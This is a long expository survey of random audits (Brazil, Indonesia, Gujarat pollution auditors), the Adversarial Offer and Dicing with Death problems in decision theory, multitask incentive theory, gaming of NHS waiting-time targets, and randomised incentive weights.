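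The researchers compared 30 audited municipalities from the high-audit-risk group with up to 90 from the rest of the country. In the comparison municipalities, about 18 per cent of the audited money was involved in corrupt purchasing. The higher audit risk reduced this share by about 10 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 17, using all the comparison municipalities). Most of the reduction came from purchases in which officials could restrict who bid. These figures overstate the sums stolen because they count the whole amount examined whenever auditors found corruption.

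The same increase in risk had no detectable effect on health services, although there was room for improvement, since about half of the households surveyed said that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to what happens after an audit. Officials must document every step of a purchase, so auditors can prove fraud, and a conviction can mean prison. An absent health worker leaves no such record and can at worst lose the job. In the inspection formula, both *s* and *F* are low, so raising *p* achieves little. Health workers may also have been unaware of the higher risk, because local media hardly reported the draw.

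The experiment found no effect on fraud in a cash transfer programme either, but there was little fraud to begin with. Neighbours and local officials can see how many children a family has, so a family that lies risks being caught even without an audit.

The main weakness of the experiment, as Zamboni and Litschig acknowledge, is that officials may have stolen from local funds instead, or waited. The audits covered only certain federal transfers, and officials knew that the extra audit risk would end in May 2010.

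Both Brazilian papers also discuss Benjamin Olken's experiment with village road projects in Indonesia, in which the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent. Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points. An audit that is sure to happen can therefore deter people, even though it is entirely predictable, if the evaluator can check everyone. But much of the money still went missing, with 24 per cent of reported funds missing overall. According to Avis and colleagues, Olken's main explanation was that the audits mostly uncovered mismanagement rather than theft.

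### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

An evaluator that sends out inspectors also has to make sure they report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the readings and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' reports had falsely put pollution below the legal limit, with many of the false readings just below it.

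The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and assigned about half of them to a new system. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each of these factories, and the regulator sent the factory a letter telling it which auditor to use. A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this percentage, but the engineers came unannounced. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

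Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties.

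The experiment is strong evidence for the package, but it can't show how much the random checks contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the assignment, the fixed pay and the checks together. They expected each to depend on the others. If factories had still chosen their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business, and the checks alone would have been a weak incentive. Without the checks, a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor. The researchers have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but they did not randomise this pay.

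Under both systems, the auditors arranged their own visits with the factories in advance, so a factory could turn on its filters for the day. An honest auditor could then look inaccurate if the engineers later arrived on an ordinary day and found higher pollution.

### Why the draw should be public

An evaluator that claims to choose at random may not be believed. Suppose the foundation's director decides in private which charities to visit. Charities with friends on the staff may expect to be left out, and will then cheat however many visits the foundation makes to others. Charities that have criticised the foundation may expect a visit whatever they do. The average probability of a visit could be 0.2 while hardly any charity believes that its own risk is 0.2.

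Brazil's government chose which municipalities to audit using the same machinery as a popular national lottery, and broadcast the results on television. A mayor can see that party connections don't affect the draw, and an official can't sell exemptions from it. Outsiders can check the results afterwards. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities with and without a previous audit on 15 characteristics. Only one differed at the 10 per cent significance level, which is about what chance would produce.

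A public draw is safe in Brazil because the audits examine money that the municipality has already spent. The auditors arrive soon after the draw, and an unfinished school can't be completed in a few days. The police in Los Angeles can announce that they randomise their patrols, but not tomorrow's routes. Similarly, a foundation that wants to count pupils can announce that its visits are random, but not their dates, because a charity that knew the date could fill its classroom for the day.

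The lottery also had to limit the auditors' opportunities for favouritism. The agency's headquarters chose which projects to examine, partly at random, and auditors had to ask permission to examine others. The auditors worked in teams and earned good salaries, which made them harder to bribe.

Brazil's procedure still left municipalities with a predictable period of safety. After an audit, a municipality could not be drawn again for between 3 and 12 lotteries, depending on the rules at the time. A charity is similarly safe for the rest of the week after its only visit. The safe period mattered less in Brazil because each audit covered the previous three or four years, so a later audit could still uncover some of what happened during it.

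A public lottery shows that the selection is fair, but it doesn't commit the government to holding another. Mayors had good reason to be unsure whether there would be one, since the number of lotteries depended on the federal budget. In the 2009 experiment, the audit agency promised to audit 30 of 120 named municipalities in May 2010, so anyone could check whether it kept its promise, and it did.

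## Choosing against someone who predicts your choice

A random draw protects an inspector because the people under inspection can't foresee the result. Without one, an opponent may be able to predict a person's decision and profit from it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the clearest example. It describes a seller who makes money from any buyer who follows causal decision theory, a leading theory of how to choose when the results are uncertain, even though the buyer knows exactly what she is doing.

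### The Adversarial Offer

The seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The buyer knows all this, and cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomising.

Of every 100 people who buy a box, 75 choose as the seller predicted, find nothing and lose $1 each. The other 25 find $3 and gain $2 each. Overall, the 100 buyers lose $25, an average of $0.25 each, while anyone who doesn't buy a box loses nothing.

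*Causal decision theory* tells the buyer to buy anyway. It judges an action by what the action would cause, and nothing the buyer does today can change what the seller put in the boxes yesterday. So he estimates how likely each box is to contain money without treating his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities he gives to the seller having predicted that he would take neither box, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, so its probability of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2, it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. The two add up to

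(*p*₀ + *p*₂) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁) = 1 + *p*₀ ≥ 1

At least one box therefore has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing $3, so it is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it. Once he has paid, though, he can treat his choice as evidence. He then thinks the box is probably empty and values it at $0.75.

An agent following *evidential decision theory* judges an action by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Buying a box indicates that the box is probably empty, so the agent declines the offer.

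Causal decision theory is popular largely because of its answer to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A very accurate predictor has put the million in the closed box only if she expected the chooser to take that box alone. The causal theorist takes both boxes, because this yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. The evidential theorist takes only the closed box and usually ends up much richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave evidential theorists better options. This reply is harder to make about the Adversarial Offer, because the buyer could have declined and kept what he had.

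### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

On Monday, the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He judges that purchase as he would a stranger's and expects it to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He is now certain to lose money, although he could have refused both offers for free. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and often treat accepting one as a sign of faulty reasoning.

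A causal theorist could answer that people should choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. Refusing both offers is clearly better than paying $0.20, so doing so would prevent Monday's loss. A plan would not help a buyer who faces only the boxes, because he has no earlier chance to make one.

### What an unpredictable coin changes

Now suppose the buyer chooses between the boxes by flipping a fair coin whose result the seller cannot predict. If she expected him to buy one box, exactly one is full. He picks it half the time, so his average gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes are full and he gains $2. As in matching pennies, he can tell her about the coin in advance without losing this advantage, provided she still fills the boxes as before.

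Causal decision theory permits tossing a coin but doesn't require it. Suppose the buyer thinks that exactly one box is full, with a 60 per cent chance that it is box 1. He then values box 1 at $1.80, box 2 at $1.20 and a coin toss between them at $1.50, so he takes box 1. A toss can never look better to him than the better box, because its value is the average of the two. He will consider tossing only if the boxes look equally good, and even then he may break the tie another way. If he always breaks ties alphabetically, the seller can learn this and exploit it.

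The coin also stops helping if the seller responds to the decision to use it. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's versions, she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to randomise. She need not know how the coin will land, only that he is the sort of person who tosses coins. Suppose she foresees this with probability *r*, and otherwise fills one box. The buyer's average gain from tossing is then

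0.5 × (1 − *r*) − *r* = 0.5 − 1.5*r*

which is negative if *r* is more than one-third. The minimax theorem offers no protection here, because it applies to games whose payoffs depend on what the players do and not on how they decided to do it.

A causal theorist who suspects that both boxes are empty will decline to buy and avoid the loss. But the seller can watch the buyer and remove the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory goes back to choosing a box directly and loses $0.25 on average.

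The coin must also be independent of whatever the seller uses to make her prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a seller who predicts by running a simulation of the buyer. If the simulated coin always lands the same way as the real one, the real buyer always picks the same box as the simulated buyer, which the seller has left empty. This could happen if the buyer is a computer program that generates its random numbers from a stored starting value, and the seller copied that value along with the program.

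### Dicing with Death

In the Adversarial Offer, causal decision theory is at best indifferent to a free coin. In his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a case where the coin costs money. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he has an appointment with him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death wrote down the city long ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where the traveller would be. If the traveller goes to the other city, he lives. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to choose the city for him by tossing a coin that even Death can't predict.

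Lu (2018) sets out Ahmed's calculation in *On Dicing with Death*. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee 0.1. If the traveller thinks Death is in Damascus with probability *q*, going to Aleppo is worth 10*q* and staying is worth 10 − 10*q*. These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. The coin gives him an even chance of survival wherever Death is, which is worth 5, or 4.9 after the fee. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends paying for the coin, however small the fee. Ahmed concludes that the theory is false, because travellers who choose a city themselves nearly always die, while half of those who pay for the coin survive.

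Lu accepts the arithmetic but thinks people misjudge the case, and compares it with two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of penalties, and the player has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper reads the player's muscles during the kick. The gadget makes those signs useless, so causal decision theory recommends using it. The second goalkeeper makes his prediction as soon as the player walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget against him would only give the player a scar, and that people who want to pay the merchant are mistaking Death for the first goalkeeper.

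The comparison explains the intuition but doesn't really answer Ahmed. If the second goalkeeper is as good as described, players who refuse the gadget will score about one penalty in a hundred, and players who use it will score about one in two. Lu grants that causal theorists do badly in Dicing with Death if such a case is possible and they cannot randomise for free, but blames the strange situation rather than the theory.

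### Deliberating until the choice is stable

Many causal theorists reply that these calculations stop too early. A traveller who leans towards Aleppo should realise that Death probably foresaw this, which makes Damascus look better. Once he leans towards Damascus, the same reasoning makes Aleppo look better. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version in which life is worth $1,000, the journey to Aleppo costs $1 and Death never errs. A traveller who is 90 per cent sure that he will stay in Damascus values staying at $100 and leaving at $899, so he becomes less sure that he will stay. If he adjusts gradually, he stops when he is 50.05 per cent sure that he will stay, because the two options then look equally good.

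Causal theorists disagree about what he should do then. James M. Joyce allows him to take either option, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what he should believe. William Harper thinks he should act as a chance device, choosing each city with the probability he has reached. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that for many such cases the argument for ending in a mixed decision rests on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

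If Harper is right, nobody needs the merchant, because the traveller's own indecision does the coin's work for free. Whether it does depends on what Death can foresee. A reply to Ahmed on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, also called *Dicing with death*, distinguishes four cases. With a fee of 0.1 and a Death who never errs about what he can foresee, the average results are:

| Death can foresee | Staying undecided until something breaks the tie | Paying for the coin |
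|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 4.9 |
| Only the coin | 5 | −0.1 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0 | −0.1 |

Paying is the better choice only in the third case. Soares and Levinstein assume that Death can foresee the tie-break, so their traveller dies wherever he goes. They call the tie-break *pseudo-random* because it looks random only to the traveller.

For the third case, the blog post argues that causal decision theory, properly applied, recommends nothing. A traveller who stays undecided expects to die, so every alternative looks better. But a traveller who is sure he will pay for the coin thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. To make skipping the coin more appealing, the post raises the fee to the loss of both arms. It admits that having no acceptable option is awkward, and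 suggests ranking the unstable options, which puts paying for the coin first. This is the answer Ahmed wanted, but reaching it requires adding a rule to the theory.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz applies the same reasoning to the Adversarial Offer. If the seller can't predict the eventual choice of a buyer who stays undecided between the boxes, the buyer makes a profit and does better than an evidential theorist who buys nothing. If she can predict it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box in that case, although one might also hold that there is no rational advice to give.

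*Ratificationism* requires choices to be stable in this way. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who knows that he will choose it. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he knows that he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he knows that he will take neither, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. If he has a coin that the seller can't predict, tossing it to choose a box is ratifiable and earns $0.50 on average. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, if she leaves the boxes empty when she expects a toss, again no option is ratifiable. The ratificationist would also have to hide that he was randomising.

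### Declining the offer

An agent who follows evidential decision theory does well in all these versions of the offer. The agent uses the coin when the seller can't foresee the toss, and declines when she would punish its use. But a different predictor can exploit this agent too. In a case that Soares and Levinstein discuss, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

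Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that her house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying does nothing about termites. A woman who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound and loses $1,000 each time, while a woman who would refuse gets it only when she has termites, which she would have had anyway.

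Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case in which one earns more than the other. He gives a case with several successive choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse. This weakens any argument that a theory is false simply because following it loses money, but the buyer still has to decide about the boxes.

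A buyer can also decline without giving up causal reasoning. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might use more than one set of probabilities, such as one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is. If he judges each purchase by the less favourable set, neither box is worth $1. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein propose a larger change, *functional decision theory*, in which people choose as if they were also deciding what any accurate model of their reasoning would do. On Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading, a buyer who follows a theory of this kind would decline the offer, but Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has yet fully specified theirs.

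### How good the prediction has to be

Some critics doubt that such predictors could exist. Lu considers two ways Death might predict the traveller's choice. Death could extrapolate from the traveller's past, but that past contains no similar meeting with Death. Or Death could simulate the traveller's thinking, but the simulation would end up as undecided as the traveller.

These doubts apply mainly to a nearly perfect predictor, and most of the argument doesn't need one. With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. A less accurate seller can still profit by putting in less money, such as $2.10 if she is right 55 per cent of the time. The causal theorist then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more and buys it for $1, but it contains on average only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. The seller can profit in this way with any accuracy above one-half,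 so the buyer is safe only if he is completely unpredictable. Similarly, the merchant's coin is worth its fee of 0.1 if Death is right more than 51 per cent of the time. The causal theorist makes the same mistake against a mediocre Death as against an almost infallible one, though he loses less by it.

If the seller offers only the boxes, she must predict perfectly to be sure of taking the buyer's money. With the option to cancel for $0.20, she no longer needs perfect prediction, because the buyer pays the fee as long as he expects to lose more than that on Tuesday. She can punish a buyer who tosses a coin only if she can also recognise when someone will randomise.

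Most people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost (about 62 per cent of the rounds that had a winner). But that program learned from many earlier moves, whereas the seller has to predict a single purchase. A computer program that always makes the same choice in the same situation is more clearly predictable, because anyone with its source code can run it and see what it will buy.

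Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory by arguing that following it makes people unpredictable. He analyses a related problem in which the chooser also bets on whether the predictor was right. In his version, a button switches between the two options, and a timer makes the current one final at an unknown moment. Causal theorists keep pressing the button, because each option looks worse once they lean towards it. Their final choice depends on small influences such as stray thoughts or an uncomfortable chair, so predicting it with even 80 per cent accuracy would require a detailed simulation of their minds. Neal concludes that forbidding people to randomise in this problem amounts to forbidding them to follow causal decision theory. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

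It would not protect a buyer who works out the value of each box and takes the better one without reconsidering. It also would not protect a buyer whose hesitation follows a habit, because the seller needs only a slight edge.

Dismissing these problems as irrelevant because nobody meets such predictors is reasonable for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor gives away large sums for no obvious reason. It is less reasonable for the Adversarial Offer, because the seller makes money from it and would have a reason to look for more predictable buyers after finding some.

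## Effort that shifts to what is rewarded, and random rewards

The seller of the two boxes had to predict what the buyer would do. Someone who works under a published pay formula has an easier job, because they can see from the formula which work is rewarded. Evaluators usually want several things from the same people, and people who know which of those things are rewarded can neglect the rest without falsifying anything. If a teacher does nothing but prepare her pupils for a test, for example, their scores may still be accurate.

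### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard model of this problem. One of its main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

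Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and creative thinking, which nobody can measure. For each extra unit of effort, the school's pay formula gives her α₁ on basic skills and α₂ on creative thinking. She does more of each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it pays. So if she does some of both,

α₁ = *C*₁ and α₂ = *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task would cost her. If she finds the two tasks equally tiring, these costs are always the same, and she will do both only if the two rates of pay are equal. If one task pays even slightly more, she puts all her effort into it. If creative thinking takes twice as much out of her, it has to pay twice as much. Economists call this the *equal compensation principle*. Effort leaves any task whose reward falls short of its relative cost.

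The school can't measure creative thinking, so α₂ is zero. By the same principle α₁ must be zero too, so the school should pay a fixed wage. This works only if teachers do something useful without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that most people enjoy their work up to a point. A teacher might happily work 30 hours a week for a fixed wage and divide those hours as the school asks. A bonus for test scores might raise her hours to 35, but she would spend all 35 on the test.

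Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The bonus would draw his effort away from what the homeowner can't measure, although the finishing date would stay as informative as ever. Frankel and Kartik also recommend putting little weight on a score that can be manipulated, but their reason is that gaming makes the score less informative.

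The case for paying no bonus at all rests on two strong assumptions, that effort moves freely between the tasks and that the neglected task is essential. If the tasks compete less directly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula gives a reduced bonus instead of none. If the tasks help each other, as when fluent readers are easier to teach to think, the best bonus is larger than it would otherwise be. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) describe the evidence on whether paying for quantity harms quality as mixed, and set out conditions under which paying by the piece can raise both quantity and quality.

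An employer can also keep the bonus and divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when two people share many small tasks, the employer should give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. A school could pay one teacher by results for teaching basic skills and pay another a fixed wage for teaching everything else.

They see a similar pattern in fast food. At the time, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a strong reason to look after it. A manager with a large sales bonus and no stake in the future might let the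 restaurant deteriorate. This explanation fits the pattern, although franchisees and managers may differ in other ways, such as how much risk they are willing to take.

### Waiting-time targets in the English health service

In 2001 the British government began giving each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a yearly star rating. The rating summarised performance against about 50 kinds of target, and a few key targets counted most. The government published the ratings to shame poor performers, and managers who missed their targets were more likely to lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

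Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Within a year of the target counting towards the star rating, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 virtually no patient in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission to hospital. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients respectively had waited that long.

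Bevan and Hood looked for three kinds of gaming that economists knew from Soviet factories:

- *Ratchet effects*: planners base next year's target on this year's output, so managers avoid doing too well. A Soviet saying had it that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. An earlier study had found the same behaviour in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.
- *Threshold effects*: performance crowds around the target, and those who were doing better have no reason to keep it up.
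- *Output distortions*: managers meet the target at the expense of something it leaves out, or misreport the result.

Most of their evidence concerns output distortions. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Those services' records showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also had some freedom to decide which calls the target covered, and the share of emergencies they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

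Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours of their entering the hospital. Some hospitals therefore made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for each emergency admission within 12 hours. Hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

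The clearest example of shifted effort comes from an eye department at a large hospital, which had a waiting-time target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and its figures for new patients seen on time were presumably accurate. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, according to staff incident forms.

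It is hard to say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In spot checks at 41 trusts, the Audit Commission found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations were caught gaming. They conclude that outsiders who see a target met can't tell whether all is well, whether something unmeasured has suffered or whether someone has changed the numbers.

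Patient surveys offer a partial check on the emergency figures. In the 2004–05 survey, 77 per cent of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, while the official figure was 96 per cent. But the survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so waiting times seem to have improved, though by less than hospitals reported. A summary of Bevan's work by LSE, where he was a professor, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the system worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". He could be right even if the eye department's existing patients were harmed, since concentrating effort on waiting times would be expected to have both effects.

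### The case for unpredictable tests

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but add some uncertainty about how the government would measure performance, because they thought that publishing every detail encouraged gaming. Hospitals could know how the process worked and see afterwards what the assessors had done, but they wouldn't know in advance what the assessors would look at. Bevan and Hood also recommended proper audits of the data and more visits in person, some of them at random.

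*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of unpredictable tests at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that people preparing for civil service examinations should not know which part of the subject the examiners would test, thus "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Bevan and Hood (2004) also used exams as a comparison, pointing out that students who can't predict the questions are safest if they study the whole syllabus.

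Ederer and colleagues also describe the law school rankings of the magazine *U.S. News*, which once published its weights: 40 per cent for reputation, 25 for selectivity, 20 for graduates' employment and 15 for resources. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their average entrance scores, or created jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would withhold some details of its method.

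But the student who studies everything is avoiding a risk, and people usually want compensation for bearing risk. A person is *risk-averse* if she prefers a certain sum to a gamble that pays the same on average. If an employer makes her pay depend on chance, she will demand a higher average wage or look for another job. Ederer and colleagues therefore asked when the better balance of effort is worth the higher wage.

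### Why no set of known contracts works

Suppose the foundation pays charities to teach both reading and arithmetic, and tests the children in both. Half of the charities find reading easier to teach and half find arithmetic easier, but only the charity itself knows which. Write *a* for a charity's effort on its easier subject and *b* for its effort on the harder one. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the cost to the charity is

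½(*a* + λ*b*)²

where λ (lambda) is how many times as costly the harder subject is. If λ is 1.2, one unit of effort on the harder subject costs as much as 1.2 units on the easier one. Each test result equals the charity's effort plus a chance error. The foundation wants both subjects taught, so its benefit gives extra weight to whichever one the charity neglects:

(δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort) ÷ (δ + 1)

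If δ (delta) is 3, the neglected subject counts three times as much as the other.

A foundation that knew which charities preferred reading could pay them 1 for each unit of reading and 1.2 for each unit of arithmetic. By the equal compensation principle, they would then be willing to teach both, but they would be indifferent between every way of dividing their effort. Ederer and colleagues assume they would choose the division the foundation likes best. This assumption favours known contracts, since an indifferent charity might choose any division.

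The foundation doesn't know which charities prefer reading, but it could offer two contracts and let each charity choose.

| Contract | Pay for reading | Pay for arithmetic | Intended for charities that prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | reading |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | arithmetic |

If we ignore the chance errors for now, a reading charity can keep at most 0.5 under contract A, by earning 1 at a cost of 0.5. If it takes contract B and teaches only reading, it puts in 1.2 units of effort, earns 1.44 at a cost of 0.72 and keeps 0.72, so it takes B. For the same reason, the arithmetic charities take A, and every charity neglects the subject it finds harder to teach.

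The foundation could add a fixed payment of 0.22 to contract A, which is just enough to make reading charities willing to take it. But arithmetic charities now get 0.94 from A and only 0.5 from B, so they are even keener on A than before. No other payments solve the problem. Let *A*ᵣ and *A*ₐ be what contract A is worth to a reading charity and an arithmetic charity, and *B*ᵣ and *B*ₐ the same for contract B. If each kind of charity is to take the contract intended for it, then *A*ᵣ ≥ *B*ᵣ and *B*ₐ ≥ *A*ₐ. But A pays more for arithmetic, so it is always worth more to an arithmetic charity, and B is always worth more to a reading charity. Putting these together gives

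*A*ᵣ ≥ *B*ᵣ > *B*ₐ ≥ *A*ₐ > *A*ᵣ

which is impossible, because *A*ᵣ can't be greater than itself. The same argument works with chance errors, because the risk they add depends on the contract and not on who holds it.

At best, the foundation can get one kind of charity to teach both subjects, and it has to overpay the other kind to stop it taking the same contract. Even a very weak preference causes this problem. Equal pay makes every charity willing to teach both subjects when λ is exactly 1, but at least half of the charities will teach only one when λ is 1.001.

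### Tossing a coin over the weights

Now the foundation announces that it will toss a coin after the tests. If it lands heads, the foundation pays β for each point in reading and *k*β for each point in arithmetic. If it lands tails, the foundation swaps the two rates. *k* is the lower rate divided by the higher one, and lies between −1 and 1. If *k* is 0, the foundation pays for only one subject, and the charities don't know which while they are teaching.

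A charity that teaches only reading is betting on heads. If it is risk-averse, it can protect itself by teaching some arithmetic as well, much as a homeowner buys insurance. Let *r* measure how strongly the charity dislikes risk. Ederer and colleagues show that a charity that teaches both subjects will choose efforts that satisfy two equations:

(1) *a* + λ*b* = β(1 + *k*)/(λ + 1)

(2) exp[*r*β(1 − *k*)(*a* − *b*)] = (λ − *k*)/(1 − *k*λ)

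Equation (1) sets the overall amount of effort, measured by its cost to the charity. If the charity adds one unit of effort to each subject, its pay rises by β + *k*β whichever way the coin lands. Under the equation, this increase must equal the cost of the two extra units. Risk aversion doesn't appear in the equation.

With λ = 1.2, *k* = 0, *r* = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side of equation (2) is 1.2, so the gap between the two efforts is (ln 1.2)/2, or about 0.09. From equation (1), *a* + 1.2*b* is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The charity therefore puts about 0.26 units of effort into its easier subject and 0.17 into the harder one.

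The gap of 0.09 is how much the charity's expected pay falls if the coin favours its harder subject. At this degree of risk aversion, a little extra money is then worth 1.2 times as much to the charity as it would be if the coin favoured the easier subject. Effort on the harder subject raises pay only when the coin favours that subject, so each unit is worth 1.2 times as much to the charity as a unit on the easier one. It also costs 1.2 times as much, so the charity has no reason to shift its effort either way.

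With a known contract that pays 0.5 for each subject, the average rates of pay are the same as under the coin toss. The charity would then put 0.5 units into its easier subject and nothing into the harder one. How much the coin toss improves the balance depends on how risk-averse the charity is:

| Risk aversion (*r*) | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
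| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Whether the foundation gains overall also depends on how much it pays. Suppose δ is 3 and the errors in the two test results are independent, each with a variance of 0.02. With *r* at 2, the foundation's benefit minus its average payment is 0.063 under the coin toss. The best menu of known contracts yields 0.047, by getting one kind of charity to divide its effort equally and letting the other kind teach a single subject. If the foundation knew each charity's preference, it could get 0.094. So in this example the coin toss recovers about a third of what the foundation loses by not knowing those preferences.

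The charities' exposure to the coin costs only about 0.002 here. Errors in the test results cost more, 0.02, because a payment that depends on one test is riskier than one that depends on the average of two.

The foundation can strengthen the incentive to balance by lowering *k*, but this also makes pay depend more on chance. If it sets *k* at −0.5, so that points in the less favoured subject reduce the payment, and doubles β to keep the overall effort the same, the charities' efforts become almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. But the cost of the errors rises fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, and the foundation's net gain falls to about 0.001. If it sets *k* at 0.5 and again keeps β(1 + *k*) the same, the two possible formulas are so similar that the charities ignore the harder subject.

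When there are many subjects, the foundation can pick a few at random and pay only for those. This also reduces the amount of testing, as in Lazear's exam example. But Ederer and colleagues show that random weights can be worth using even when the evaluator can measure everything.

### When randomising loses

Ederer and colleagues proved that a known contract beats any coin toss of this kind in each of three situations.

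If the foundation knows which subject a charity finds harder, it can pay more for that subject. This is how it gets 0.094 in the example instead of 0.063.

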